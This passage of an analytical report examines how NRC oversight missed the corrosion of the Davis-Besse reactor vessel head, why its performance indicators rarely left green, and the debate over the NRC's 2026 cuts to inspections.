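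The NRC had a reasonable case for being selective. It told GAO that it concentrated on the systems that mattered most to safety, and that it could do so because more than 25 years of operating experience had improved performance at the plants. The vessel head was important equipment, but the NRC had judged in 1993 that any corrosion of the head would be found in time, and it did not test that judgement at Davis-Besse.

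### Information that each party took on trust

The NRC's main objection to GAO's draft report was that it lacked balance. In its reply of 5 May 2004, the NRC stressed its reliance on licensees and complained that GAO had written as if agency staff should have known about the thick layer of boric acid on the head. The later criminal case confirmed that the agency had a point. The NRC had also enforced its rule on accurate information at times. In the 2003 financial year, it proposed fines totalling $120,000 against two licensees for incomplete or inaccurate information.

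But the false statements in the criminal case date from autumn 2001, and the NRC had misjudged the plant for years before that. The rule also does little when a company sincerely believes something untrue, or when its files contain the correct information and nobody asks for them.

When the NRC accepted the industry's safety case in 1993, it relied on the Babcock & Wilcox Owners Group's assumption that plants would repair leaking flanges when they found them and clean the head at each refuelling shutdown, so that deposits from a cracked nozzle would stand out. Davis-Besse had promised the NRC that it would make these repairs, but its engineers ranked the leaks by severity and left some for the next shutdown. Replacing the flange gaskets took five refuelling shutdowns.

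Nobody outside the plant checked whether it had done what its owners' group had promised. A former chairman of the group told the task force that each utility's representative was expected to make sure his own plant did what was needed. The group did no reviews of its own, and the NRC did not usually inspect whether plants had kept these promises.

On 29 November 1999 the NRC closed its file on Davis-Besse's answer to the 1997 letter about nozzle cracking, using standard wording and relying on the owners' group's programme. The NRC's handbook for project managers said if staff had not reviewed an answer in detail, the closing letter should warn that the agency might inspect the matter later. The letter to Davis-Besse contained no such warning, and no inspection followed.

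Conditions inside the plant also affected what got written down. The engineering staff fell from 218 in 1991 to 123 in 2001, and the engineering budget fell by almost 60 percent after inflation. Managers and engineers told the task force that people did not always report problems, because whoever reported one often got the job of fixing it. NRC inspectors chose their samples from the reports that were filed.

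This evidence bears on GAO's most contested recommendation, that the NRC develop a way to spot early changes in how a company approached safety. The NRC refused to assess "safety culture" directly and routinely, because it considered such judgements subjective and thought that involvement in a licensee's organisation would amount to managing the plant. It maintained that its existing work was adequate, including its inspections of the programmes through which employees raise concerns and its checks, during problem-handling inspections, on whether they felt free to do so. GAO replied that it wanted the NRC to analyse data for changes in performance or attitude, not to tell companies how to run their plants.

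At Davis-Besse the existing work had not been adequate. In February 2001 NRC inspectors commented favourably on how free staff felt to speak up. The task force later learned that the plant's ombudsman had apparently never processed a concern about how thoroughly workers had cleaned the head in 2000. The NRC was right to be wary of subjective grades, given its experience with SALP, but some warning signs were numbers that needed little interpretation, such as the 44 percent fall in engineering staff and the 11 times committees put off the access openings. The NRC could have asked for such figures without running the plant.

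### Signs that people explained one at a time

Three facts together pointed to the head: the untraced leak, the rust, and the boric acid that flange leaks did not explain. The resident inspectors knew most, perhaps all, of these facts, but their branch chief did not know about the third.

A hypothetical calculation shows why it matters whether one person weighs all three facts. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a nozzle is leaking, or odds of 1 to 19. Suppose also that each fact is three times as likely at a plant with a leaking nozzle as at one without.

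- One fact changes the odds to 3 to 19, or a chance of about 14 percent.
- Three independent facts change them to 27 to 19 (3 × 3 × 3 = 27), or about 59 percent.

Three people who each knew one of these facts would have a fairly minor suspicion of a leak, but one person who knew all three would think a leak more likely than not.

Real warning signs are seldom independent. Until May 1999, the relief valves could explain both the rise in leakage and the fouled coolers as benign. After workers restored the valve piping, people at the plant should have given each remaining sign more weight. Instead, many of them went back to blaming flange leaks, although that spring's inspection had found none.

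The task force found the same pattern among the groups responsible for reviewing the whole plant. Davis-Besse had an independent safety engineering group, which the owner had started after a serious loss of feedwater in 1985. In August 1999 this group reviewed the response to the leak and judged it appropriate overall, although it found that nobody had clearly taken charge of the leakage procedure. The company disbanded the group in 2000 and gave its work to the quality auditors, who soon afterwards praised the cleaning of the head. In 2001 another plant review body noted that an active leak was fouling the coolers, which the staff already knew.

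Some symptoms also hid others. The radiation monitors' iodine, noble gas and particle channels shared one alarm in the control room. When boric acid clogged the iodine filter, the iodine detector could take four to eight hours to recover, and during that time the alarm could not sound again if the other two channels detected a leak. The task force concluded that the monitors were out of service during those hours, regardless of what the operators had recorded.

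Its recommendations on this point were mostly about people's habits. It called for more training for NRC staff in asking questions and noticing their surroundings. It also recommended that the NRC improve the summaries inspectors used to choose reports for closer study, since one summary had left out the colour and quantity of the material on the head. Finally, it asked for guidance on two kinds of repetition that were common at Davis-Besse and easy for an inspector to check: repeated entries into time-limited licence conditions, and repeated jobs that exposed workers to radiation.

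### Problems that never became findings

Inspection findings were supposed to cover what the indicators could not. But a finding exists only after an inspector has looked at something, judged that the licensee handled it badly, and written it up. The task force thought some failings related to the Davis-Besse leak should have become findings, but none did.

For example, the plant relied on a 1992 evaluation to show that fouled coolers would still work in an accident. The evaluation assumed winter conditions, although the coolers had to work in summer too. It also assumed, with no supporting tests or calculations, that steam from the accident would wash the boric acid off. NRC inspectors knew that workers were cleaning the coolers. Two inspections covered those workers' radiation safety, but neither examined the leak that made the cleaning necessary.

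In August 1991 the NRC issued Inspection Procedure 62001, "Boric Acid Corrosion Prevention Program". Inspectors using it were to check that a plant had a programme to control such corrosion, that its written procedures were adequate and that staff followed them. Regional offices could choose whether to use it, and nobody ever used it at Davis-Besse, even for the senior resident inspector's special inspection of the corroded spray valve. The NRC cancelled it in 2001 because inspectors had seldom used it. A companion procedure, on how plants learned from events elsewhere, had the same history.

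The task force thought that using the two procedures might have led to changes at the plant, but it accepted that the procedure might not have changed the inspector's conclusions in the spray valve inspection. The procedure would at least have directed him to the plant's methods for finding small leaks, and the plant's own procedure did not list Alloy 600 components among the main places to look until May 2002. Inspectors can neglect an optional check because it is worthless or because nobody has yet had a reason to suspect a problem, so little use was a poor reason for cancelling the procedure.

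Some matters were too uncertain to count as findings. For example, inspectors recorded the rust on the filters, but the NRC has no record that they later followed up on the search for its source. An open anomaly is an abnormal sign that someone has recorded but nobody has explained or corrected. The new process assigned colours to findings and indicators but not to open anomalies, so an anomaly could remain on file for years without affecting a plant's grade.

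The task force recommended longer follow-up of issues that had not become findings. It also wanted inspectors to assess the safety implications of long-unresolved problems, repairs spread over several shutdowns, and modifications that managers kept postponing. Davis-Besse had all three. These recommendations would add work, because plant staff write thousands of reports a year and most unexplained signs turn out to be harmless. The NRC would still need to decide which signs could indicate serious damage.

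### The attention loop

Davis-Besse's grades also influenced how closely the NRC looked at the plant. GAO concluded that the agency's view of FirstEnergy as a good performer had led to fewer inspections and fewer questions about the plant. NRC staff told the task force that in performance review meetings before April 2000, they spent most of their time on plants under extra oversight and substantially less on those they thought good. While signs of the leak were accumulating, managers and staff at the Region III office were also concentrating on other troubled plants, which left fewer people and less management attention for Davis-Besse.

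A good grade can lead to fewer inspections, which produce fewer findings, and the lack of findings then supports the good grade. The new process made part of this loop explicit, because plants with all green results normally received only the baseline inspection programme.

The numbers below are hypothetical. Suppose a plant has a hidden fault, and each inspection has an independent 10 percent chance of noticing it. The chance that a series of inspections finds the fault is one minus the chance that all of them miss it:

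- With 20 inspections: 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88, or 88 percent.
- With 5 inspections: 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41, or 41 percent.

Under the same assumptions, a clean record is stronger evidence when it comes from more inspections. Suppose one plant in ten has such a fault before anyone inspects. If 20 inspections of a plant find nothing, the chance that it has the fault falls from 10 percent to a little over 1 percent, compared with about 6 percent after only 5 inspections.

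| | 20 inspections a year | 5 inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding the fault within a year | 88 percent | 41 percent |
| Average wait before someone finds it | About 6 months | About 2 years |
| Chance of a hidden fault after a year with no findings | 1.3 percent | 6.2 percent |

Both plants would be green after a clean year, even though the second had received a quarter of the scrutiny. The wait also matters, because at the corrosion rate seen in tests, boric acid could corrode through the Davis-Besse head in about 20 months, less than the average wait with five inspections a year.

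The model overstates the value of repeated inspections because it treats them as independent, whereas people who share a mistaken belief tend to miss the same thing. Many of the people involved at Davis-Besse thought that boric acid on a hot head was dry and harmless, so sending more of them might have achieved little. Better-informed inspectors could have found the fault in fewer visits. If each inspection had a 30 percent chance of finding it, 5 inspections would succeed 83 percent of the time (1 − 0.7⁵), almost as often as 20 inspections at 10 percent. This supports the task force's emphasis on training and on sharing what other plants had learned.

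The NRC did not have enough people to examine every plant closely, so it sensibly sent more inspectors to plants it knew were in trouble. But a lack of findings could be mistaken for good performance if no one considered how many inspections had taken place or what they had covered. For example, the NRC's February 2001 inspection of how Davis-Besse handled its own problems was the first in two and a half years. The new process initially required such an inspection every year, and the task force thought the NRC should have done it earlier in the first year.

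### How the NRC checked its own work

The NRC had reviewed some relevant parts of its own work before 2002, but the results did not prompt it to look harder at Davis-Besse. In 1990 it published an audit of boric acid programmes at 10 plants. It rated eight satisfactory, including Davis-Besse, and two good. The auditors recommended that Davis-Besse formally train its boric acid inspectors and formally document their inspections. The NRC did not go back to check, and the company could later find no evidence that it had done either. Both weaknesses showed again in the April 2000 shutdown.

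The agency also reviewed how it learned from events at reactors, in 1994 and again in 1998. The task force found that both reviews had concentrated on efficiency. The 1994 review aimed to reduce duplication but acknowledged that overlap could be useful because a second look made it less likely that someone would mishandle an event. The 1998 review recommended fewer notices to the industry and an end to much of the routine screening of events and inspection reports.

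In 1999 the NRC abolished its Office for Analysis and Evaluation of Operational Data, which it had set up after Three Mile Island to look for longer-term patterns. Other offices took over its functions, but the task force found that afterward the agency generally did not review trends in failures at American or foreign plants. Nobody had systematically assessed how the cuts affected the quality of the work. From 1998 to 2000 the NRC sent the industry no notices on boric acid leaks or corrosion, although such leaks continued and Davis-Besse had its spray valve event in that period.

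Other measures of the NRC's own activity could be misread in the same way. The agency eliminated its backlog of generic issues between 1996 and 2001, while staff were adding very few new ones. It had sent out 17 documents on boric acid since 1980, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, had issued another 18, most of them on the same subject. The leaks and corrosion still kept recurring. The task force took this as evidence that the documents had not been effective, and recommended that the NRC verify what licensees did in response to its most important ones.

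The NRC had already reviewed incidents at other plants, including Millstone, South Texas and Indian Point 2. GAO found that such reviews had identified several of the problems that later contributed to the failure at Davis-Besse, such as poor communication. GAO thought that a system for checking whether earlier remedies had worked might have helped resolve those problems before the corrosion occurred.

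### Whether people or indicators failed

This record could be read as a failure of people, with the indicators playing only a small part. Under the new process's guidance, inspectors were supposed to read the plant's problem reports and follow up anything that could be important to safety. The task force thought the report of 15 gallons of red-brown material on the head plainly qualified. It also thought the unresolved leak was just the kind of problem the February 2001 inspection was meant to examine. An inspector who had followed the guidance more closely could have found the damage even while every indicator was green.

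The dates also support this reading. Most of the signs appeared before April 2000, while the NRC still relied on its managers' judgement, and those managers also rated the plant highly. The leakage indicator was introduced less than two years before the discovery, so it cannot explain how the NRC missed roughly the first four years of warnings. Returning to broad grades based on opinion would not have solved the problem.

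However, the people who missed the leak were partly using the same standard as the indicators, since regional staff were reassured that leakage was below the licence limit. The task force also found that real and perceived weaknesses in the guidance had contributed to the failure. It noted that the resident inspectors had to learn the new process during the April 2000 shutdown, which may have distracted them.

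The task force found that the NRC had followed its own rules in grading Davis-Besse, given the indicators and findings it had. This is a serious criticism of the grading system's design, because staff who applied the rules correctly to that information would still have put the plant in the best column. Better inspectors could have prevented the wrong grade. Because the indicators were nearly always green, any weakness in the inspections affected the grade almost directly.

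In its 2004 reply to GAO, the NRC objected to GAO's account of NRC decisions and to two of the five recommendations, but it agreed that its oversight programme should have identified some of the changing conditions at the plant for follow-up.

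## What was changed afterwards and whether the indicators improved, 2003 to 2026

After Davis-Besse, the NRC changed what operators had to examine, what its inspectors looked for, and how news of problems at one plant reached the people overseeing the others. It changed the performance indicators much less, and it seems never to have redesigned the one for coolant leakage.

### Repairs to inspections and follow-up

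The NRC ordered operators of pressurized water reactors to inspect their vessel heads and told them what to look for. According to the NRC's backgrounder, many operators then installed new heads made with more crack-resistant alloys. A new head protects against this hazard better than any indicator because it helps prevent the cracks that lead to leaks.

The agency also wrote procedures for checking plants' boric acid programmes, trained inspectors to detect corrosion and leakage, and worked with the American Society of Mechanical Engineers on better standards for inspecting reactor parts. It reorganised how it studies events at other plants, and a formal process now passes potential problems to the staff who need to know. Inspectors can more easily look up how earlier cases turned out. At Davis-Besse, the NRC kept up extra inspections until 2009 and reviewed 20 assessments of the plant by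 outside organisations.

The NRC was slower to act on GAO's recommendations. In a letter to Congress, Diaz (2005), then the NRC's chairman, listed three of the five as still open. He maintained that plant licences and the Action Matrix already gave the agency a well-defined process for shutdown orders, but he promised extra guidance for cases they did not cover. He expected new guidance on risk estimates to take two to three years. It would set requirements for information quality and for documenting decisions. He agreed that the NRC had documented its 2001 decision on Davis-Besse poorly.

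GAO had also asked for early warning signs of a weakening safety culture. In August 2004 the commissioners told the staff to give safety culture more weight in "cross-cutting" issues, meaning weaknesses such as poor problem-solving that can affect every part of a plant, and to develop a process for deciding when the NRC should evaluate a licensee's safety culture. The NRC added these changes to the Reactor Oversight Process in 2006. But the evaluations were for plants in the degraded columns of the Action Matrix, and Davis-Besse had been in the first column until workers found the hole. Inspectors could identify cross-cutting issues at a green plant, but only from inspection findings, and they had written none about the leak.

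### The indicator for uncorrected leaks

In one of its recommendations, the task force asked the staff to keep improving the barrier indicators and to study whether a new one could track the number, duration and rate of coolant leaks that a plant had identified but not corrected.

The important addition was duration, which the existing indicator did not measure, so a small leak could last for years without changing the colour. An indicator of open leaks would get worse the longer a plant left them unrepaired. Davis-Besse would have scored badly in the 1990s, when its engineers put off repairing some leaking flanges until the next refuelling shutdown, up to two years away. The spray valve that leaked again after the 1998 restart would have counted too, since staff knew about the leak and chose to monitor it.

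Whether the new indicator would have caught nozzle 3 depends on what "identified" means. In licence terms, a leak is identified when someone knows its source. Nobody knew the source of this leak until March 2002, so the indicator would not have counted it before then. If "identified" means that staff have noticed a loss of coolant and not stopped it, the unexplained leakage after May 1999 would have counted as at least one open leak, which by February 2002 would have been open for 33 months.

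A joint NRC and industry group agreed that the idea was likely not feasible. NRC staff recorded this conclusion, but not the reasons for it, in their evaluation of the indicators for 2005. Davis-Besse suggests one difficulty, which is that plant staff cannot count leaks they have not located. An unexplained leakage of 0.2 gpm could come from one leak or from ten.

The group did accept a smaller change, agreeing that the existing indicator should measure unidentified instead of identified leakage, averaged over a period long enough to show a plant's normal level and any trend. This would have suited Davis-Besse well, since leakage there stayed far above its usual level after the 1999 repairs. The owners' groups for Westinghouse reactors and boiling-water reactors were collecting data and expected results in autumn 2006.

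The NRC does not appear to have adopted the change. On its *Performance Indicators* page, last reviewed in August 2025, two indicators still turn white above 50 and yellow above 100, the same thresholds that the barrier indicators had in 2000. This is not conclusive, because a plant could report either kind of leakage as a percentage of its limit, but an indicator of departures from a plant's own normal level would be unlikely to use those thresholds.

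The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) reports that every indicator that changed from green between 2015 and 2024 involved a plant transient, a disturbance such as a sudden shutdown. If so, the leakage indicator stayed green at every American reactor for those ten years.

### Why the indicators were hard to change

No regulation required licensees to report their indicators. A working group of NRC and industry representatives met monthly to discuss the programme, and changes generally needed both sides' agreement, so the industry had something close to a veto over the indicators the NRC used to grade it.

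NRC staff took their doubts about the indicators to senior industry managers in 2005. The managers replied that the NRC had accepted the industry's performance in 1995 to 1997 when it set the thresholds, so tightening them would mean "ratcheting" the standard above the agreed level. They also argued that:

- inspections, which cover more ground, should be the main way to detect decline;
- the existing indicators had already led companies to improve safety in ways the NRC's records did not capture;
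- a new indicator could have unintended consequences.

A dispute over the indicator for unplanned scrams turned on this objection. Its formula used 7,000 hours of running a year because plants ran about 80 percent of the time in the mid-1990s. By 2005 the average was almost 91 percent, or about 7,950 hours a year, and staff proposed to use that figure. Take a plant with three scrams in 7,500 hours, where white begins above 3:

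- Old formula: 3 ÷ 7,500 × 7,000 = 2.8, which is green.
- Proposed formula: 3 ÷ 7,500 × 7,950 = 3.18, which is white.

The industry opposed the change because it required better performance than had been agreed. NRC staff thought it would preserve the original purpose, which was to identify plants with four scrams, or with three scrams and below-average running time. Both descriptions are accurate. A fixed standard is fair to companies and shows how much they have improved since 1997. But an agency that uses its indicators to decide where to send inspectors needs to know which plants are doing worst now, and a fixed standard becomes less useful for that as the average improves.

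Staff also wanted to lower the red threshold for scrams from 25 a year. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that advises the commissioners, had recommended this, but the threshold was still 25 in August 2025.

The working group did complete one large reform. It replaced the indicators for the availability of safety systems with the Mitigating Systems Performance Index, which combines the reliability and availability of equipment such as emergency pumps with each plant's risk model. The two sides finished a pilot in 2003, argued over how good the plants' risk models had to be, and moved the start from January to April 2006 because many plants were not ready. Both sides wanted this change and risk models could supply its thresholds, but neither was true of changing the leakage indicator.

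### The dispute over Davis-Besse's sirens

Each company calculated its own indicators, and people read the definitions differently. In April 2005 the working group had 24 unanswered questions about how to count particular events. It cut the backlog to two by January 2006, after the NRC gave one of its division directors the final say in disputes.

Davis-Besse was one of the disputed cases. In January 2005, ten months after the NRC approved its restart, the agency determined that the plant had reported discrepant data for its alert and notification system, the sirens that would warn nearby residents of an accident. When this happens, the NRC can declare the data invalid and colour the indicator gray until inspectors establish the right colour. Staff used this process only twice in 2005, at Davis-Besse and in a case about emergency pumps at the Waterford plant in Louisiana, which was still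 open at the end of the year.

The evaluation for 2005 does not explain what was wrong with the siren data, so the case is not evidence that the company meant to mislead anyone. Inspectors verified indicator data about once a year, so an error could go unquestioned for a year or more. Staff found the correction process slow and costly, and counted five significant discrepancies in 2005, after none in the previous two years. Since Davis-Besse was still under extra scrutiny, an ordinary plant with the same error might have kept its indicator colour for longer.

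### Almost everything turns green

In the first year, most of the indicators for initiating events and mitigating systems flagged between 3 and 6 percent of plants, close to the 5 percent the NRC had expected. The share fell sharply the next year.

| Year | Times an indicator went from green to white | Of these, unplanned scrams | Of these, coolant leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 37 | 3 | 2 |
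| 2001 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 2002 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| 2003 | 15 | 9 | 1 |
| 2004 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| 2005 | 11 | 3 | 0 |

In the NRC's evaluation, which leaves out the security indicators, the share of indicator results outside green fell from 1.18 percent in 2000 to 0.47 percent in 2004 and 0.34 percent in 2005. The share fell in 2005 even though indicators crossed the green threshold more often than in 2004, probably because they returned to green sooner. About 100 reactors each reported 15 indicators four times a year, or roughly 6,000 results, so 0.34 percent is about 20 results nationwide.

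Some indicators rarely showed a problem. Nine of the 15 were green at every plant throughout 2005. Four, including the one for radioactivity in the coolant, had not turned white at any plant since the process began.

Whole-plant ratings followed the same trend, but more slowly, because inspection findings also counted towards them. The industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), reported in *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (March 2020) that about three-quarters of plants were in the first column of the Action Matrix in the first year.

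| Period | Reactors in the first column |
|---|---|
| First year, 2000 to 2001 | About 75 percent |
| Average, 2000 to 2010 | About 80 of 103 |
| Last quarter of 2019 | All |
| 2021 | 91 of 93 |
| 2025 | 90 of 95 |

The average for 2000 to 2010 comes from the Union of Concerned Scientists, the 2021 figure from Dalton (2022), *NRC Reactor Assessments Show All But Two Units In Top Performance Category*, and the 2025 figure from Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

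Davis-Besse was one of the two reactors outside the first column in 2021, because of a finding from a scheduled cybersecurity inspection. The other was Callaway in Missouri, where the scram indicator worked as intended after the reactor had three unplanned scrams in 2020 and ran for fewer hours than normal.

### Better plants or less sensitive indicators

The plants improved. NEI reports that unplanned reactor trips, or scrams, have fallen by a factor of about six since the late 1980s. This is good evidence because scrams are hard to overlook or miscount. In 2026, NRC staff found that scrams since 2020 had run at about half the rate of the first five years of the oversight process, despite a slight recent rise. Accident precursors had fallen by about 60 percent in 25 years. The criteria for a precursor had stayed much the same, and the NRC does not rely on a company's own score to count one.

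NEI also cites NRC risk models in which more reliable equipment and fewer upsets cut the risk at representative plants by a factor of 3 to 7. This estimate covers only the risks that the models include. In 2001 NRC staff left corrosion of the vessel head out of their risk estimate for Davis-Besse, an omission that more reliable equipment would not have corrected.

Other parts of NEI's case are weaker. NEI treats the growing share of plants in the first column as a clear sign of improvement, but Davis-Besse was in that column while acid was eating through its vessel head. NEI also counts shorter refuelling shutdowns, which shrank to about a third of their 1990s length, as evidence of good management. They may well be, but in April 2000 workers at Davis-Besse reinstalled the head on schedule with boric acid still on it.

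The indicators became less able to identify weak plants. The best example is the count of safety-system events. It identified every watch-list plant in the NRC's tests before 2000, but it turned white at three plants in 2000 and at none in the next five years.

Better maintenance could explain some of that. But the Idaho National Laboratory, which read the same event reports for the NRC, counted more of these events than the companies did. Part of the difference was in potential failures, such as a design error that might have disabled a pump in an earthquake. NRC staff wrote that companies had reported these more often before the new process began, and less consistently afterwards. An industry review blamed confusion over the reporting rule. That may be right, since the two sides disagreed about what counted as a reasonable expectation that a system would fail. Either way, the indicator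 had become easier to keep green even if the equipment stayed the same.

The speed of the first fall, from 37 crossings to 10 in a year, also suggests that changes in equipment explain only part of it. Some plants probably began the process with white indicators because of trouble in the late 1990s, which then dropped out of their running totals. Companies also learned how to count each indicator and how to manage it.

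NRC staff thought that better performance explained some of the decline, and that the indicators had focused companies' attention and helped to improve safety. But in their 2004 review they concluded that the indicators had helped less than they had expected to identify poor performers early, and they repeated this concern the next year. In an October 2005 survey with 21 responses, industry representatives generally found the indicators useful, while members of the public and advocacy groups thought they conveyed little information because they were almost always green.

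The Union of Concerned Scientists made the same complaint in 2011, citing a 2006 GAO investigation that found the indicators green more than 99 percent of the time. But it thought the process had done more good than harm in its first decade, and considered Palo Verde in Arizona the process's best result. All three reactors there spent more than four of the ten years outside the first column. The indicators helped start the extra scrutiny that ended with new managers, and inspections kept it going.

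The organisation's more serious charge was that the number of reactors with bad grades depended on how many inspectors the NRC had, as well as on the condition of the plants. It noted that each of the NRC's four regions had five or six reactors outside the first column in an average quarter. This is weak evidence, because those numbers are 19 to 25 percent of each region's reactors, and similar shares would also be expected if plants were about equally good everywhere. The organisation itself called its evidence circumstantial and anecdotal.

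### What one green result is worth

A figure such as "99 percent green" shows how often indicators are green. Readers cannot tell whether that is reassuring without also knowing how often a failing plant's indicators would be green, and nobody has measured that.

Suppose, purely as a hypothetical, that 1 plant in 100 is failing in some serious way. An indicator is green at 99 percent of sound plants and at 95 percent of failing ones. Among 10,000 plants, 100 are failing and 9,900 are sound:

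- Failing plants that show green: 100 × 0.95 = 95.
- Sound plants that show green: 9,900 × 0.99 = 9,801.
- Chance that a green plant is failing: 95 ÷ (95 + 9,801) = 0.0096, or 0.96 percent.

Before anyone looked at the indicator, the chance was 1 percent. The green result has lowered it by four hundredths of a percentage point.

A result outside green is more informative. It would appear at 5 failing plants and 99 sound ones, which raises the chance of failure to about 4.8 percent. It therefore makes sense to follow up a white indicator, even though about 19 in 20 follow-ups would find a sound plant.

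The value of green depends almost entirely on how often failing plants show it:

| Share of failing plants that show green | Chance that a green plant is failing | Chance that a plant outside green is failing |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 0.96 percent | 4.8 percent |
| 50 percent | 0.51 percent | 34 percent |
| 10 percent | 0.10 percent | 48 percent |

Repeating the measurement helps only if each result is independent of the others. If the quarters were independent, eight green results in a row would lower the chance in the first case from 1 percent to about 0.7 percent. At Davis-Besse, the leakage indicator left out the nozzle leak every quarter for the same reason, so the quarters were not independent and the green results after the first provided no further evidence.

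The figures in the example apply to one indicator and to failures in general. An indicator can work very well for one kind of failure and be useless for another. The scram indicator, for instance, is very good at identifying plants that keep shutting down unexpectedly. Inspections have to catch the failures that the indicators miss, and the NRC began cutting inspections in 2025.

### Executive order 14300 and the plan for new indicators

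The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to report on how it could improve its oversight and inspection of reactors. On 23 May 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14300, "Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission", which directed the agency to revise the Reactor Oversight Process to reduce unnecessary burdens and respond to credible risks. The order also set an 18-month limit on licensing decisions for new reactors, according to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026).

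NRC staff planned to write a new set of indicators that covered each cornerstone more fully, and then to review inspections in light of what the new indicators still left out. They dropped the plan soon after starting. The industry told them that the NRC already had access to plant data it could use to direct inspections, and staff concluded that a wholesale revision would not bring the expected benefits. They decided instead to review indicators case by case from January 2026. That review appears to have produced no decision on the leakage indicator by December 2026.

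The staff went ahead with the inspection review anyway. Under the original plan, stronger indicators would have replaced some of the inspectors' work, but inspections would now be reduced while the indicators stayed the same.

NRC staff had proposed a smaller version in June 2019. *Fewer nuke plant inspections considered*, in The Calvert Recorder, reported that they wanted to inspect how plants handle their own problems once every three years instead of every two. Steny Hoyer, then the House majority leader, objected that the public should have a say. The same package would also have usefully tightened the rules by keeping a white indicator in the Action Matrix until a follow-up inspection had succeeded. At Davis-Besse, a rule like that could have stopped a brief white result from lapsing when the 1999 repairs lowered the leak rate. The problem-handling inspection was still on a two-year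 cycle when staff took up the matter again in 2025.

### The inspection cuts of March 2026

From 1 July 2025 the NRC told its regions to inspect the minimum number of samples under each procedure, where they had previously aimed for the middle of a range. Staff proposed the rest of the cuts in February 2026. Their estimates are for a typical two-reactor site:

| Area | Hours a year before | Hours a year proposed | Change |
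|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 | −30 percent |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 | −56 percent |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 | −36 percent (staff's estimate) |
| Security | 287 | 149 | −48 percent |
| Indicator checks, problem handling and event follow-up | 327 | 165 | −49 percent |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 | −38 percent |

The staff kept the seven cornerstones, the Action Matrix and the rule of at least two resident inspectors per site. But several of the changes concern faults that Davis-Besse exposed.

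They kept the inspection of reactor barriers largely as it was, since a failure there could be serious, but cut the hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion. They cited survey data and industry performance. The cut is defensible because the many new vessel heads in service make the hazard smaller than in 2002, but it weakens one of the changes made in response to the hole.

Staff also abolished the separate procedure for verifying indicator data and moved its main elements into other inspections. Inspectors had told them that the work wasn't worth the time, and few of the errors found had changed a plant's column. Emergency preparedness indicators, which include the sirens, would be checked every two years.

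Inspectors record a problem as a finding only if it is "more than minor", and staff also proposed to raise that threshold. A problem with safety equipment or barriers would need to have some actual effect on performance, such as making the equipment inoperable. A loss of safety margin that left the equipment operable would count as minor.

The new rule would probably have made the careless cleaning at Davis-Besse in April 2000 a minor issue. An inspector could have shown that workers put the head back with boric acid on its centre, but not that this affected the barrier, because nobody yet knew of any damage to the steel. The company would still have had to correct the problem, but the NRC would not normally have published it as a finding. At least one member of staff formally objected to the rule change, and the NRC did not release the objection.

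Staff warned in their list of pros and cons that less inspection could delay discovery of early signs of decline, and that some hidden faults might go unnoticed without large team inspections. They also expected that fewer green findings could affect cross-cutting issues, which the NRC had strengthened after Davis-Besse to take better account of safety culture.

The commissioners approved the proposals on 25 March 2026 with some changes, which Tomas Herrera, their acting secretary, sent to the staff. The most relevant change kept the team inspection of problem handling, but every three years instead of every two. Staff had wanted to end it as a routine inspection because none of the 12 white findings under that procedure in ten years had come from the team visits. In *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Weaver argued for keeping it because every cornerstone depends on a company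 finding and fixing its own faults. Obadina and Siwy write in *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes* that the team would shrink from four members to two and cover one area instead of four.

Davis-Besse's record supports both positions. The February 2001 team was the NRC's best chance to find the leak, but the team missed it. A smaller team that came less often would be even less likely to choose the right report out of thousands.

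The commissioners also cut the new 175-hour engineering inspection from once a year to once every three years. That removes about 117 hours a year, while the problem-handling inspection adds back about 35. The total works out to roughly 1,160 hours, although the NRC still estimated the reduction at 38 percent in its press release.

### The arguments over the cuts

Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, said the changes would "right-size" oversight and let the agency and the industry concentrate on what matters most. Weaver concluded that the NRC could reduce oversight without compromising safety. He said inspection hours had barely changed since 2000, while precursors, scrams and serious findings had all fallen, and modifications made after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan had lowered the risk of an accident further.

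Jeremy Groom, who was running the NRC's reactor regulation office, said inspections in security, radiation protection and emergency preparedness "don't yield a lot of findings" because companies managed those areas well (Nilsen 2026, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*, CNN).

This argument is stronger than the reasoning that failed at Davis-Besse. The NRC has inspected each site for around 2,000 hours a year over twenty-five years, and a lack of findings after that much work is better evidence than a lack of findings at a plant that few people visited. But that record comes from the programme that the NRC is now cutting. If each inspection has a 10 percent chance of noticing a hidden fault, as in the earlier hypothetical, a 40 percent cut from 20 inspections a year to 12 would lower the chance of finding it within a year from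 88 to 72 percent (1 − 0.9¹²) and raise the average wait from six months to ten. The loss will be smaller if the NRC removes only the least useful inspections.

One of the trends that staff cited, the number of accident precursors, also depends on inspection, because the NRC counts degraded equipment as a precursor only after someone discovers it. The hole in the vessel head did not appear in the statistics for 2000 or 2001, while it was growing. Fewer inspections could therefore lower the precursor count for a while without making any plant safer. Scram counts do not have this problem, because a scram is evident without an inspection.

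Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, compared the direction of policy with Japan before Fukushima, where the regulator had let the operator inspect itself, and told CNN that the United States no longer had an independent regulator. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists blamed Trump's executive orders, under which the White House budget office can now review the NRC's reactor safety rules. Japan's collusion between government and operator went far beyond a cut in inspection hours, and the NRC still has resident inspectors on site. The comparison fits the security drills better, because in April 2026 the commissioners decided to phase out NRC-led drills by 2028 and have licensees run them while the NRC observes (Nuclear News, *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*, 2026).

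Stephen Burns, a former NRC commissioner, did not object to a reduction in itself but said the NRC had to evaluate whether it had done the right thing. An NRC employee who spoke to CNN anonymously did not expect the cuts to cause a major accident but thought inspectors would miss things. The employee also said inspectors had made significant safety findings that the plants had not made.

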